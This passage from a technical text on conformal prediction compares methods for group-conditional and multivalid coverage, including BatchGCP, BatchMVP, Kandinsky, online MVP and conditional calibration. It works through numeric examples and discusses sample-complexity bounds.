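In his draft textbook *Uncertain*, Roth derives the same method differently. He starts with an algorithm that finds a group with the wrong coverage, shifts the threshold for all its members until coverage is right, and repeats this for other groups. Each shift can make coverage wrong in groups where it was right. The shifts are only additions, so their order does not matter, and the final result is f₀ plus one total shift per group. Minimising the pinball loss finds suitable totals directly.

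The method needs little computation. The user solves one convex problem with one variable per group, then adds up a few coefficients for each new input. The user never refits the predictor. Jung and colleagues report that calibration took a few seconds with tens of thousands of points. In their experiments on synthetic and census data, group coverage was close to the target, while the largest-threshold method over-covered many groups.

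### Exact coverage in two groups, but not in their overlap

In the example with groups A and B, let f₀ be zero, and let a and b be the two coefficients. Inputs in A only get threshold a, inputs in B only get b, and inputs in both get a + b. There is no intercept, meaning no coefficient that applies to everyone. The conditions for 90 per cent coverage in A and B, each of which has a mass of 0.6, are

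0.4a + 0.2(a + b)/4 = 0.54,

0.4(b/2) + 0.2(a + b)/4 = 0.54.

Subtracting one from the other gives b = 2a. Then 0.55a = 0.54, so a ≈ 0.982, b ≈ 1.964 and a + b ≈ 2.945.

| | Largest threshold | BatchGCP with A and B | BatchGCP with A, B and their overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, A only | 2.8 | 0.982 | 0.9 |
| Threshold, B only | 2.8 | 1.964 | 1.8 |
| Threshold, both | 2.8 | 2.945 | 3.6 |
| Coverage, A only | 100% | 98.2% | 90% |
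| Coverage, B only | 100% | 98.2% | 90% |
| Coverage, both | 70% | 73.6% | 90% |
| Coverage, all of A | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Coverage, all of B | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Coverage, everyone | 94% | 93.3% | 90% |
| Average threshold | 2.8 | 1.77 | 1.80 |

BatchGCP reaches the target in both A and B with much smaller thresholds than the largest-threshold method. But it covers only 73.6 per cent of the cases in their overlap, and high coverage in the rest of each group offsets those misses. The guarantee does not apply to the overlap because it was not one of the groups named in advance.

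Adding the overlap of A and B as a third group fixes this. The coefficients are 0.9 for A, 1.8 for B and 0.9 for the overlap, so inputs in the overlap get a threshold of 3.6. The average threshold rises by less than 2 per cent.

Marginal coverage is also not guaranteed when the list of groups omits the whole population, and in this example it is 93.3 per cent. Adding an intercept, which is equivalent to listing everyone as a group, makes it exactly 90 per cent. Here the intercept would also correct coverage in the overlap, because every input belongs to A or B, so the coverage rates for A, B and everyone together determine the rate in the overlap. With more groups, or with inputs that belong to none, an intercept is generally not enough to correct coverage in overlaps.

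### Fitting the thresholds on a finite sample

In practice the method minimises the average pinball loss over n calibration points, and coverage is no longer exact. One source of error is the points that lie exactly on the fitted threshold, where the loss has a kink. If the scores are continuous, there are at most d such points, where d is the number of coefficients. Coverage of the n_G calibration points in G is then between 1 − α and 1 − α + d/n_G. With 20 groups (d = 20), a group of 500 points could be over-covered by up to 4 percentage points on the calibration data.

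A larger concern is that the coefficients fit the calibration points better than they fit new points, and BatchGCP has no equivalent of the "+ 1" that corrects for this in the split method. With one group of five points and a 90 per cent target, BatchGCP returns the largest score as its threshold, which gives an average coverage of 5/6, or 83 per cent. The Mondrian method would return an infinite threshold, from which the user could tell that there are too few data. BatchGCP's threshold is finite, so the user might not notice the problem.

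The available guarantees hold with high probability for the calibration set used, and they require independent data. In the original bound by Jung and colleagues, the coverage error shrinks only like n^(−1/4), and the score distribution must not be too concentrated anywhere. The constants are also large, and with 20 groups and 15,000 points the bound allows an error of more than 100 percentage points, so it guarantees nothing.

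Bairaktari, Wu and Wu (2025), in *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction*, proved a better bound for the same kind of regression. With probability at least 1 − δ, the coverage error in every listed group is at most

(1/P(G)) × ( C√(d/n) + d/n + max(α, 1 − α)√(2 ln(4/δ)/n) ),

where P(G) is the group's share of the population and C is a constant whose value they do not give. The error now shrinks like n^(−1/2), which is the best possible rate. For small groups, however, the factor 1/P(G) makes the bound very cautious. With 15,000 points and δ = 0.05, the last term alone is about 4 percentage points for a group that makes up half the population and 43 for a group that makes up 5 per cent. If that smaller group overlapped with no other, its 750 points would give the Mondrian method a standard deviation of about 1 point. The gap reflects a loose bound more than a bad method. Duchi's bound for thresholds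 fitted once, described earlier, grows only with 1/√P(G).

### Choosing among ready-made sets

Deng and colleagues build a prediction set for each group by split conformal prediction, then learn which of these sets to use for each input. This avoids fitting a new threshold function. The procedure divides the data into three parts.

1. Train a model for each group on the first part.
2. Calibrate each group's model on that group's points in the second part.
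3. Use the third part to learn a rule that picks one of the sets for each input, where the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise.

The third step uses *multi-group learning*, a family of algorithms that produce one predictor which does nearly as well in every group as the best candidate for that group. One of the candidates for G is the set calibrated on G itself, which misses about α of the time. The final rule therefore cannot miss much more often than that in any group. With probability at least 1 − δ, its miscoverage in every group is at most

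α + c√( log(|𝒢|/δ)/n_cal + log(|𝒢|/δ)/n_mg ),

where |𝒢| is the number of groups, n_cal and n_mg are the group's points in the second and third parts of the data, and c is an unspecified constant.

The bound depends on the number of points in the group and only on the logarithm of the number of groups, so it suits long lists of groups. It also needs no assumption about how smooth the scores are. When Deng and colleagues published the bound, it shrank faster with sample size than the bound for BatchGCP, but the 2025 result removed that advantage.

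The method also has drawbacks. Splitting the data into three parts leaves less for each step, and the final rule is complicated and chooses at random among the sets for the groups the input belongs to. The loss counts only misses, so the guarantee doesn't limit over-coverage. Deng and colleagues argue that their sets will still be shorter on average than those of the largest-threshold method, because the rule uses the shorter set at least some of the time.

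For nested groups, such as countries, regions and towns, they give a simpler rule without randomness. It starts with the set for the whole population and moves down the tree. At each group it switches to the group's own set only if this lowers the miss rate there by more than

18√( (4 log|𝒢| + log(8/δ)) / n_mg ).

With 20 groups and δ = 0.05, this margin exceeds 100 percentage points until a group has about 5,500 examples in the third part of the data. Detecting that a group has 58 per cent coverage instead of 90 would take about 54,000 examples. A user with an ordinary amount of data would have to choose a smaller margin, and the proof would no longer apply.

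### Groups defined by the input and the answer together

BatchGCP requires groups that depend only on the input. But someone who screens online comments may also want the right coverage among toxic comments that mention a particular religion, and that group depends on toxicity, which is the label the model has to predict. The Mondrian method allows groups that depend on the label, but only if they do not overlap. Kandinsky conformal prediction allows such groups to overlap.

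This method runs the same pinball regression, but with indicators of whether the pair (x, y) belongs to each group. The threshold f(x, y) therefore depends on the candidate answer y, and the prediction set contains every y with s(x, y) ≤ f(x, y). The bound above also applies to these groups. The bound assumes that scores have a continuous distribution given the group memberships, which the user can ensure by adding a little random noise to the scores.

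The method still fits only one regression, but it has to check each candidate answer against a separate threshold. This is easy for ten labels and can be awkward for a continuous answer, as in full conformal prediction. A variant that repeats the regression for each new input has a smaller average error but takes far more computation.

A company may want equal coverage across ethnic groups but not know each customer's ethnicity. It can then replace the indicator of group membership with the probability that the customer belongs to the group, given the input and the answer. The guarantee assumes that these probabilities are correct, but in practice the company has to estimate them.

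Bairaktari and colleagues tested this version on toxic comments, with 16 overlapping groups defined by eight demographic attributes and two labels. With an average of more than 500 calibration points per group, it had the smallest average coverage error of the methods they compared. With 250 points, separate thresholds for toxic and non-toxic comments did better. That simpler method ignores the demographic attributes, so its error did not shrink with more data. In a second test, which predicted incomes in up to 31 US states without using the state as an input, Kandinsky again had the smallest average error, but one of its two versions gave larger sets as the number of states grew.

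### Which groups to list

The user has to fix the list of groups before looking at the calibration scores. Groups found by searching those scores for poor coverage are partly the result of chance, and the proofs above do not apply to them. The user can search the training data for groups, because that search does not use the calibration points.

The list of groups should include the whole population and any overlap that matters in its own right. With few groups, the user can list every combination of memberships. *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization* (2026) does this for four overlapping groups, which can have up to 16 combinations. If its only coefficients are one per combination, BatchGCP fits each combination separately and becomes the Mondrian method without the "+ 1". It has an advantage over the Mondrian method when the user lists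 the main groups and a few important overlaps.

Each extra group leaves less calibration data for each threshold. If two groups have similar score distributions, separate thresholds add sampling error and do little for coverage. The groups most worth listing are those where the model's errors are unusually large or a miss is unusually harmful. Where a miss is unusually harmful, the Mondrian method also lets the user set a stricter coverage target than for other groups, as long as the target is set in advance.

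Aldirawi and Guo show that cleverer calibration does not remove the minimum of nine points per group for a 90 per cent target. Suppose a group has five calibration points, and a rule that ignores their order returns a threshold below the maximum possible score. Those points could have come from a bag of six in which the sixth scores above the threshold. The new point then has a 1/6 chance of being the sixth and falling outside the prediction set, which is more than the 10 per cent allowed. A rule that must work for all exchangeable data and uses only this group's points therefore has to return every possible answer. Using data from other groups can give smaller sets, but then the guarantee needs further assumptions or becomes approximate.

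Nine calibration points are enough for the average guarantee but not for a stable threshold. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) recommends about 100 per group. It covers models that combine several sources of data, such as images and text, any of which may be missing. Each combination of available sources is a group, so five sources give 31 groups and require at least 3,100 calibration points, or more if some combinations are rare. When there are too few points, the paper suggests merging combinations that differ in only one or two sources. The coverage target then holds on average over the merged group, but coverage may still be too low for one of the original combinations.

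## Adding multicalibration: coverage for each group at each threshold

BatchGCP gives every listed group the right coverage on average, but a user acts on one prediction set at a time, and the group average may describe that set badly. Suppose a method ignores the input and returns every possible answer nine times out of ten and the empty set otherwise. Its coverage is 90 per cent in the whole population and in every group, but none of its sets is useful. Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022) use this example in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* to explain why coverage should also be right at each value of the threshold. Checking coverage at each threshold reveals the problem, because the full sets have a very high threshold and 100 per cent coverage, while the empty sets have a very low threshold and no coverage.

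### From calibrated averages to calibrated thresholds

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30 per cent of the days with a 30 per cent forecast, and likewise for every other forecast value. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced *multicalibration* in a 2018 paper of that name. It requires calibration within every group on a list, and the groups may overlap. Their version applies to means, so the average outcome among members of a group who receive the prediction v should be v.

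Quantile multicalibration applies the idea to a predicted threshold f(x). Among the members of each group who receive the threshold q, a share 1 − α should have a score of at most q. This is the same condition as multivalid coverage.

Exact agreement is too much to ask of a function fitted to data, so the definition needs a tolerance. Let a *cell* be the part of a group G that has one particular threshold q. Write P(G, q) for the cell's mass, the probability that a new input falls in it, and e(G, q) for its coverage error, the difference between its coverage and 1 − α. Jung and colleagues call f ε-approximately quantile multicalibrated if, for every listed group G,

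Σ P(G, q) e(G, q)² ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over all threshold values q. The function f must take only finitely many values, because otherwise a cell could contain a single input.

No term in the sum can exceed ε, so the coverage error of a cell is at most √ε/√P(G, q). This bound allows large errors in rare cells, and the bound on a group's average error is also looser for small groups. With ε = 0.001, the typical (root-mean-square) error across thresholds is at most about 3 percentage points for the whole population, but up to 14 points for a group that makes up 5 per cent of it.

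Because the coverage errors are squared, a value of ε that looks strict may exclude very little. With a 90 per cent target, the method that mixes full and empty sets has a total of 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09 for the whole population. A method that always returns every possible answer has a total of 0.1² = 0.01. So ε = 0.01 would allow a method that never rules anything out, and a useful tolerance has to be well below 0.01.

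### BatchMVP: repairing the worst cell

Jung and colleagues' algorithm for quantile multicalibration is called BatchMVP (Batch Multivalid Predictor). It uses a fitted model and its scores, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and never refits the model.

1. Start from any threshold function and round its values to the grid 0, 1/m, 2/m, …, 1.
2. For every group and every grid value, compute the cell's mass times its squared coverage error on the calibration data.
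3. If these products add up to at most ε for every group, stop.
4. Otherwise take the cell with the largest product and shift the threshold of all its members, up or down, to the grid value that brings their coverage closest to 1 − α.
5. Return to step 2.

BatchMVP produces a starting function and a list of shifts, each for one group and one threshold. For a new input, the user goes through the list in order and applies a shift only if the input is in that shift's group and the input's current threshold is the one listed for that shift. BatchMVP cannot add up its shifts as BatchGCP does, because each shift can change which later ones apply.

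The extra condition can help in the example with groups A and B, where BatchGCP reached the target in each group but not in their overlap. Only inputs in the overlap have the threshold 2.945, so they form their own cell even though the overlap was not listed as a group.

| Cell | Mass | Coverage | Mass × squared error | Threshold after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B, at 2.945 (the overlap) | 0.2 | 73.6% | 0.0054 | 3.6 |
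| A, at 0.982 (A only) | 0.4 | 98.2% | 0.0027 | 0.9 |
| B, at 1.964 (B only) | 0.4 | 98.2% | 0.0027 | 1.8 |

BatchMVP repairs the overlap first, then the two other cells. After these three shifts, coverage is 90 per cent everywhere, and the thresholds match, apart from rounding to the grid, those that BatchGCP found only when the user listed the overlap as a third group. This requires a small enough tolerance ε. Before any repair, the total for group A is 0.0027 + 0.0054 = 0.0080, so with ε = 0.01 the algorithm would stop without changing anything.

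The result also depends on the starting point. The largest-threshold method gave all inputs the threshold 2.8, so each group has a single cell, with exactly 90 per cent coverage. This function is therefore perfectly multicalibrated for A and B, and BatchMVP would not change it, although coverage in the overlap is only 70 per cent. Multicalibration separates inputs only if they differ in their listed groups or in their current thresholds.

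Adding the whole population to the list gets the algorithm moving. From the common threshold of 2.8, it then makes five shifts.

| Cell to repair | Mass × squared error | Shift | Expected pinball loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, at 2.8 | 0.0016 | 2.8 to 2.0 | 0.200 |
| A, at 2.0 | 0.0027 | 2.0 to 2.8 | 0.184 |
| B, at 2.8 (the overlap) | 0.0080 | 2.8 to 3.6 | 0.168 |
| A, at 2.8 (A only) | 0.0040 | 2.8 to 0.9 | 0.094 |
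| B, at 2.0 (B only) | 0.0040 | 2.0 to 1.8 | 0.090 |

The final thresholds are again 0.9, 1.8 and 3.6. Along the way, the worst cell's product rises from 0.0016 to 0.0080 before it falls, because correcting one group increases the error in another. The pinball loss starts at 0.216 and falls at every step.

### Why the repairs come to an end

The fall in pinball loss guarantees that the algorithm stops. As we raise a cell's threshold, its expected loss changes at a rate equal to its coverage minus (1 − α). If a cell's coverage is too low by e and we raise its threshold until coverage reaches 1 − α, the loss falls at rate e at the start and at rate zero at the end.

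How much it falls in between depends on how suddenly coverage can change. Jung and colleagues assume that, for every input, the probability that the score lies in an interval of length t is at most ρt. Coverage then rises by at most ρ per unit of threshold, so the shift must have a length of at least e/ρ. The total fall in the cell's loss is at least the area of a triangle with height e and base e/ρ, which is e²/(2ρ). The same argument works in the other direction for a cell with too much coverage. Averaged over the whole population, one exact repair lowers the loss by at least

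P(G, q) e(G, q)² / (2ρ).

The numerator is the product by which BatchMVP chooses its cell, so the algorithm always makes the repair with the largest guaranteed gain.

As long as it has not finished, some group has a total above ε. That total comes from at most m + 1 threshold values, so the worst cell has a product of at least ε/(m + 1), and an exact repair lowers the loss by at least ε/(2ρ(m + 1)). Moving to the nearest grid value instead of the exact one gives back at most ρ/m². With m = 8ρ²/ε, and at least three grid steps, the net fall is at least ε²/(32ρ³) per round. The loss starts no higher than 1 and cannot go below 0, so BatchMVP stops after at most

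32ρ³/ε² rounds.

The number of groups does not appear in this bound. Adding groups increases the number of cells the algorithm must examine in each round, but not the amount of loss it has to remove.

### The bounds in numbers

With ρ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound on the number of rounds is 320,000. Even after that many rounds, a cell with 4 per cent of the population may have a coverage error of √0.01/√0.04 = 0.5, so with a 90 per cent target, its guaranteed coverage is only 40 per cent. Reducing the error bound to 5 percentage points requires ε = 0.0001, which raises the bound on the number of rounds to 3.2 billion.

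Even these figures are for ρ = 1, the easiest possible case. For scores between 0 and 1, ρ = 1 means the scores are uniform for every input, so a single threshold of 0.9 would give every input 90 per cent coverage without any algorithm. In the A and B example, where scores run from 0 to 4 before rescaling, ρ is 4. With ε = 0.001, the bound is about 2 billion rounds, although three rounds are enough.

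If many scores are tied, no finite ρ exists. Adding random noise to the scores restores the assumption, but uniform noise with a width of 0.01 only guarantees ρ = 100, which multiplies the bound on the number of rounds by a million.

The proof so far assumes that coverage is known. A finite calibration set gives only estimates of it, and each repair is another chance to fit noise. In every round the algorithm chooses a group, a threshold and a shift. With 20 groups and a grid of 100 steps, it has about 204,000 options per round, and the number of functions it could produce is multiplied by that factor each time. Jung and colleagues prove their guarantee for new data by allowing for all of these functions at once. The algorithm can therefore reuse one calibration set throughout, whereas earlier analyses of multicalibration for means required fresh data or added noise in each round.

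The price is an enormous sample. To guarantee with probability 1 − δ that BatchMVP stops within 8ρ³/ε² rounds on the calibration data, their theorem requires

n ≥ 92,928 × ( ln(128ρ³/(ε²δ)) + (8ρ³/ε²) ln(ρ⁴|𝒢|/ε²) ) × max( ρ⁴/(4ε⁴), ρ⁶/ε⁴ ),

where |𝒢| is the number of groups. With 20 groups, ρ = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 9 × 10¹⁸ calibration points.

A second bound uses the number of rounds the algorithm actually took, which is usually far smaller than the number used in the first bound. If the algorithm stopped after 45 rounds and the other values are as before, the bound adds about 0.01 to the tolerance, doubling it, when there are roughly 380 billion calibration points. With 15,000 points it adds more than 90, although the quantity it limits can never exceed 0.81. The theorems show that the method works in the limit and what its accuracy depends on, but at realistic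 sample sizes they guarantee nothing about a particular fitted function.

The user therefore needs another way to decide when to stop. Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, treat BatchGCP and BatchMVP as forms of boosting, which improves a predictor through a series of small corrections. The only difference is that BatchGCP uses a constant correction for each group, while BatchMVP uses one for each group at each threshold. Ye and Li propose corrections on one part of the data and measure the remaining violations on another, and they prove that their stopping rule ensures multicalibration when the procedure halts. Their measure of violation for a cell is the square root of BatchMVP's product. They also find a trade-off between calibration and prediction loss, and use early stopping to keep the corrections from overfitting.

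Sampling error is one reason for such caution. If a group contains half of 15,000 calibration points and its thresholds spread evenly over 100 values, each cell has 75 points, and estimated coverage has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. A coarser grid puts more points in each cell and makes the estimates steadier, but it adjusts the thresholds less finely.

### Four methods on synthetic and census data

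Jung and colleagues compared BatchMVP with BatchGCP, split conformal prediction and the largest-threshold method. All four used absolute errors as scores and had a coverage target of 90 per cent. The results are averages over 50 runs.

The synthetic data had 10 yes-or-no features and 90 continuous ones. Each yes-or-no feature defined two groups, which made 20 overlapping groups. The answer was a linear function of the features plus normal noise. The i-th yes-or-no feature added i to the variance of the noise when it was present. Of 40,000 points, 5,000 went to fitting a linear regression, 15,000 to calibration and 20,000 to testing. BatchMVP used a grid of 100 steps.

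The census data came from the 2018 American Community Survey, and the task was to predict a person's income. The groups were the two sexes and the five racial categories with the most data. For each of the ten largest US states, 60 per cent of the data went to training and 20 per cent each to calibration and testing, and BatchMVP used 300 steps. The table gives the results for the synthetic data and for California. "Threshold error" is the mean squared coverage error across the thresholds within a group, weighted by group size.

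| Method | Synthetic: group coverage | Synthetic: threshold error | California: group coverage | California: threshold error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | Too low in noisy groups, too high in quiet ones | Low where membership hardly affects the noise, higher elsewhere | Too low in some groups, too high in others | Near zero in some groups, much larger in others |
| Largest threshold | Well above target in nearly all groups | High in all groups but one | Well above target in some groups | Near zero in some groups, much larger in others |
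| BatchGCP | Almost exactly 90% | Nearly as low as BatchMVP | Almost exactly 90% | Higher than BatchMVP |
| BatchMVP | Within about 1 point of 90% | Low | Almost exactly 90%, slightly less close than BatchGCP | Very low in all groups |

The largest-threshold method also gave much larger sets on the census data. On the synthetic data, it did well only for the noisiest group. That group's own threshold is usually the largest, so its members usually get the threshold calibrated for them. Both older methods had large coverage errors in some cells that contained a large share of the data. BatchMVP had large errors only in rare cells, which the definition permits.

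BatchMVP stopped after an average of 45.5 rounds on the synthetic data and 10.6 on the California data. In the other nine states, the average was between 9.7 and 13.2. The worst-case bound is hundreds of thousands of rounds or more, so it is not useful for estimating the running time.

BatchGCP has no guarantee at individual thresholds, but on the synthetic data it did about as well as BatchMVP at those thresholds and had better group coverage. This is probably because of how the data were designed. The variance of the noise is a sum of contributions from the yes-or-no features, and its square root, which determines the right threshold, is also close to a sum. A threshold built from one coefficient per group can therefore be nearly right for every input, which leaves the extra condition little to correct. In the A and B example, no such sum fits, and coverage is worse where the two groups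 overlap.

A third test gave a similar result. The inputs were whole numbers below 5,000, and the 15 groups were the multiples of 1, 2, 3, up to 15, so the first group contained every input. The noise depended on how many groups a number belonged to. Both methods came close to the target in every group, with threshold errors of around 0.001. BatchMVP's coverage varied less between runs.

BatchMVP has a clear advantage only in the census test, where the groups are easy to handle. Each person has one sex and one racial category, so the seven groups produce only 12 combinations, if we count all the unlisted categories as one. The Mondrian method could calibrate each combination separately and guarantee its coverage, as long as none was too small. Jung and colleagues did not compare BatchMVP with this approach. BatchMVP is more useful when there are too many combinations to calibrate separately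 and an additive threshold also fits badly.

A user can reasonably run BatchGCP first, with the whole population included as a group, and then measure coverage at each threshold on fresh data. If coverage in large cells is clearly off target, the user can then run BatchMVP with the BatchGCP thresholds as its starting function. BatchMVP's repairs lower the pinball loss further but can slightly disturb group coverage, as they did in these experiments.

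### When answers arrive one at a time

All the batch guarantees require new cases to resemble the calibration data. An online version of multivalid prediction removes this requirement but needs the true answer after every prediction. Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2022) proved in *Online Multivalid Learning* that such a method exists, and Bastani and colleagues turned it into a practical algorithm called MVP.

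In each round, the algorithm receives a new context, chooses a threshold, outputs a prediction set and then receives the true answer. The cases need not be exchangeable. The proof allows an adversary to choose each case based on all the previous rounds, so it covers time series, gradual drift and sudden changes. The score function may also change from round to round, so the user can keep retraining the model on all past data without setting any aside for calibration.

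Without a distribution over the data, coverage can only mean the frequency of correct sets. For each combination of a group and a narrow range of thresholds, the share of correct sets among the past rounds in that combination must be close to 1 − α. The condition on thresholds is especially important here because alternating between full and empty sets in the right proportion achieves the required overall frequency whatever the data are.

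The algorithm of Gupta and his co-authors solves an exponentially large optimisation problem in every round, and its error bound for a cell with n out of T rounds is of order √T/n. MVP only records coverage for each group and threshold range, and its error bound is of order 1/√n. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a cell that occurred 100 times in 10,000 rounds has an error bound of about 1 under the earlier algorithm, which guarantees nothing, and about 0.1 under MVP. No method can do much better, because coverage would still have chance fluctuations of order 1/√n even if the thresholds were exactly right for a known distribution.

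Bastani and colleagues report that MVP can outperform split conformal prediction even on independent data when the model must be trained and calibrated on the same stream, because MVP doesn't divide the data between the two tasks. But MVP only suits tasks where the true outcome is known soon after the prediction, such as forecasting a shop's sales for the next day. A hospital that predicts disease may never find out whether an untested patient had it.

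### Coverage as the absence of regret

The pinball loss explains the online guarantee as well as the batch one. In online learning, *regret* is the difference between the loss an algorithm has accumulated and the loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Many simple algorithms keep average regret close to zero, but *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth, 2025) shows that low regret on the pinball loss often doesn't give the right coverage.

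A bound on ordinary regret guarantees coverage if the scores are independent draws from one distribution and the algorithm chooses its thresholds without looking at the context. If the thresholds depend on the context, this guarantee fails, even for independent data. Suppose the context reveals the score exactly, and the algorithm always sets its threshold 0.001 below it. With a 90 per cent target, its loss is 0.0009 per round. No fixed threshold can match that if the scores vary widely, so the algorithm has no regret, even though it misses every answer. Measuring regret separately within each group doesn't help, because the same thing can happen inside every group.

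The right notion is *swap regret*, which measures, for each threshold value q, how much lower the loss would have been with some other fixed value in all the rounds where the algorithm chose q. If coverage in those rounds was off by e, the triangle argument from BatchMVP shows that another value would have lowered the loss by at least e²/(2ρ) per round. So if swap regret is close to zero, coverage at every frequently chosen threshold must be close to the target. Conversely, if coverage is right at q, the slope of the loss there is zero, and since the loss is convex, no other value would have given a lower loss.

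Ramalingam and colleagues prove this equivalence under a mild smoothness assumption and extend it to groups, showing that having no swap regret within any group is equivalent to multivalid coverage. Any algorithm with low group-wise swap regret is therefore a multivalid conformal method, and several efficient algorithms of this kind already existed.

They also study a simpler online counterpart of BatchGCP for users who need only group-conditional coverage. It keeps one coefficient per group and adjusts them by gradient descent on the pinball loss after each answer. They prove that the accumulated coverage error within each group grows at most like √T over T rounds, so the average error approaches zero for any group that keeps occurring in a fixed share of the rounds. In their experiments, this method reached the target coverage faster than MVP, but it has no coverage guarantee at individual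 thresholds.

### How many calibration points the guarantee needs

The 9 × 10¹⁸ points above come from the analysis of one algorithm. Researchers established only in 2026 how many points the task itself requires. They use a slightly different measure of error,

max over listed groups G of Σ P(G, q) |e(G, q)|,

which weights the absolute errors instead of their squares. From here on, ε is the tolerance for this measure. Always returning every answer gives 0.1 with a 90 per cent target, so a useful tolerance must again be smaller than that.

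*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that about 1/ε³ independent points are necessary and sufficient for multicalibration error ε, up to logarithmic factors. The result holds for means and for quantiles of scores with a bounded density, so it applies to conformal thresholds. With ε = 0.01, this is about a million points, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Calibrating a mean without groups takes only about 1/ε², or 10,000 points, because a single constant prediction is enough.

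The necessity proof constructs a problem in which the learner must recover many hidden bits. There are m equally likely inputs, with m close to 1/ε, and the quantity to predict rises from one input to the next. At every second input, a hidden bit determines whether there is a small extra step of order 1/m. The number of groups grows only like a power of log(1/ε), but any predictor that is multicalibrated on them must come close to the true values and so reveal the bits. Each data point carries information of order 1/m² about the bits, and there are about m/2 bits, so the learner needs on the order of m³ points.

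The cubic rate applies to the hardest problems in which the list of groups grows as ε shrinks. A fixed list divides the inputs into a fixed number of group combinations. If the user treats each combination separately, the rate for means returns to 1/ε², but the constant grows with the number of combinations. Multicalibration is a way to avoid treating every combination separately.

The paper also covers the squared measure, using a version that matches Jung and colleagues' definition for the whole population and is more lenient for smaller groups. Under this measure, the required number of points is about 1/ε^(3/2), whereas the requirement proved for BatchMVP grows like 1/ε⁶. Much of the BatchMVP requirement may therefore come from the proof or the algorithm rather than the difficulty of the task. It is unknown whether BatchMVP needs close to that many points.

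The algorithm that reaches the cubic rate processes the calibration data one point at a time with an online method, then averages the rules it used along the way. The resulting predictor is random, so two identical patients could get different thresholds. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, prove that the randomness is unnecessary for means. Their algorithm returns a fixed function and needs about

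(1/ε + log |𝒢|)/ε²

points, which matches the cubic rate. The best earlier result for fixed functions was about 1/ε⁶.

Fixing the random choices in advance works if no single input is common, but it can fail otherwise. Noarov and Roth give an example with two equally likely inputs, one whose outcome is always 0 and one whose outcome is always 1. A random predictor gives the first input the prediction 1/3 two thirds of the time and 2/3 otherwise, and does the reverse for the second. It is perfectly calibrated, because the outcome is 1 in a third of the cases with the prediction 1/3 and in two thirds of the cases with the prediction 2/3. If each input instead gets one of the two predictions permanently, the calibration error is at least 1/6. They solve this by estimating the mean outcome of each repeated input and restricting its predictions to a range around that estimate. The range is narrower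 the more often the input occurs, so fixing the choice does little harm. The theorem covers only means, so it doesn't establish whether a fixed function can reach the cubic rate for quantiles, and hence for conformal thresholds.

Some users also want to know how bad the misses are. A natural measure is conditional value at risk, the average score among the cases beyond the quantile. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) shows that calibrating a quantile and this average together takes about 1/ε⁴ points, again up to logarithmic factors. Calibrating k quantities that build on one another takes about 1/ε^(k+2) points for k of two or more. With ε = 0.01, adding the size of the misses to the coverage guarantee raises the requirement from about a million points to about 100 million.

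## Recomputing the threshold for every new input

BatchGCP fits its threshold function once, using only the calibration points. The function therefore fits those points better than new ones, and in small samples it covers too few new cases. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, remove this imbalance by applying full conformal prediction to the threshold. They keep the predictor and its scores fixed, add the new input to the calibration data with a guessed score, and refit only the threshold function. This method, called conditional calibration, reaches the target coverage in every listed group at any sample size, even when the groups overlap.

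### The algorithm

The user first chooses d features of the input, such as age or group membership. The threshold function is a weighted sum of these features. For a new input x, the method works as follows.

1. Guess a value t for the score of the new point.
2. Find f_t, the weighted sum of features with the smallest total pinball loss on the n calibration points and the extra point (x, t).
3. Accept t if t ≤ f_t(x).
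4. Repeat for every other value of t.
5. Output every candidate y whose score s(x, y) is an accepted value.

A candidate answer affects the regression only through its score. The predictor runs once at x and needs no refitting, so a network that took a week to train adds no more work at this stage than a linear predictor would.

### With a constant threshold it is split conformal prediction

If the only feature is a constant, each fit returns a single number. Suppose the calibration scores are 1, 2, 4 and 7 and the target is 70 per cent. With the guess included there are five scores, and the fit returns the fourth smallest, which minimises the pinball loss because 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 rounds up to 4.

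| Guess t | The five scores | Fitted threshold | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 | 4 | Yes |
| 6 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 | 6 | Yes |
| 7 | 1, 2, 4, 7, 7 | 7 | Yes |
| 9 | 1, 2, 4, 7, 9 | 7 | No |

The method accepts every guess up to 7, the same threshold that split conformal prediction would use. In general, the fitted value is the k-th smallest of the n + 1 scores, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉. A guess is at or below this value exactly when it is at or below the k-th smallest of the n old scores. If (1 − α)(n + 1) is a whole number, several values minimise the loss, and the smallest of them gives the split threshold. The "+ 1" in the split formula is there because the fit includes the new point. No such formula exists for overlapping groups, so conditional calibration has to refit.

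When a group has too few points, the refit also restores the warning that BatchGCP lacks, by returning a prediction set that contains every possible answer. With five points and a 90 per cent target, the regression includes six scores, the five old ones and the guess's own, and their 90 per cent quantile is the largest. The guess's score can't exceed the largest of the six, so the method accepts every guess.

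### What it guarantees

Let w be any non-negative weighted sum of the chosen features. Gibbs and colleagues prove that coverage is at least 1 − α in a population where each input counts in proportion to w. If the scores have a continuous distribution given the input, they also bound the error in both directions, for every weighted sum w:

|E[w(X)(1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α))]| ≤ (d/(n + 1)) × E[max |w(Xᵢ)|],

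where the maximum runs over all n + 1 points. When the features are indicators of the listed groups, this becomes

1 − α ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X) | X ∈ G) ≤ 1 − α + |𝒢|/((n + 1)P(G)),

where |𝒢| is the number of groups and P(G) is the share of the population in group G.

The proof combines the slope of the pinball loss with the symmetry argument for full conformal prediction. Consider the round in which the guess equals the true score, so that all n + 1 points are real data. If no score lies exactly on the fitted threshold, the slope of the total loss is zero in the direction of w, which means that

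Σ w(Xᵢ)(1{Sᵢ ≤ f(Xᵢ)} − (1 − α)) = 0,

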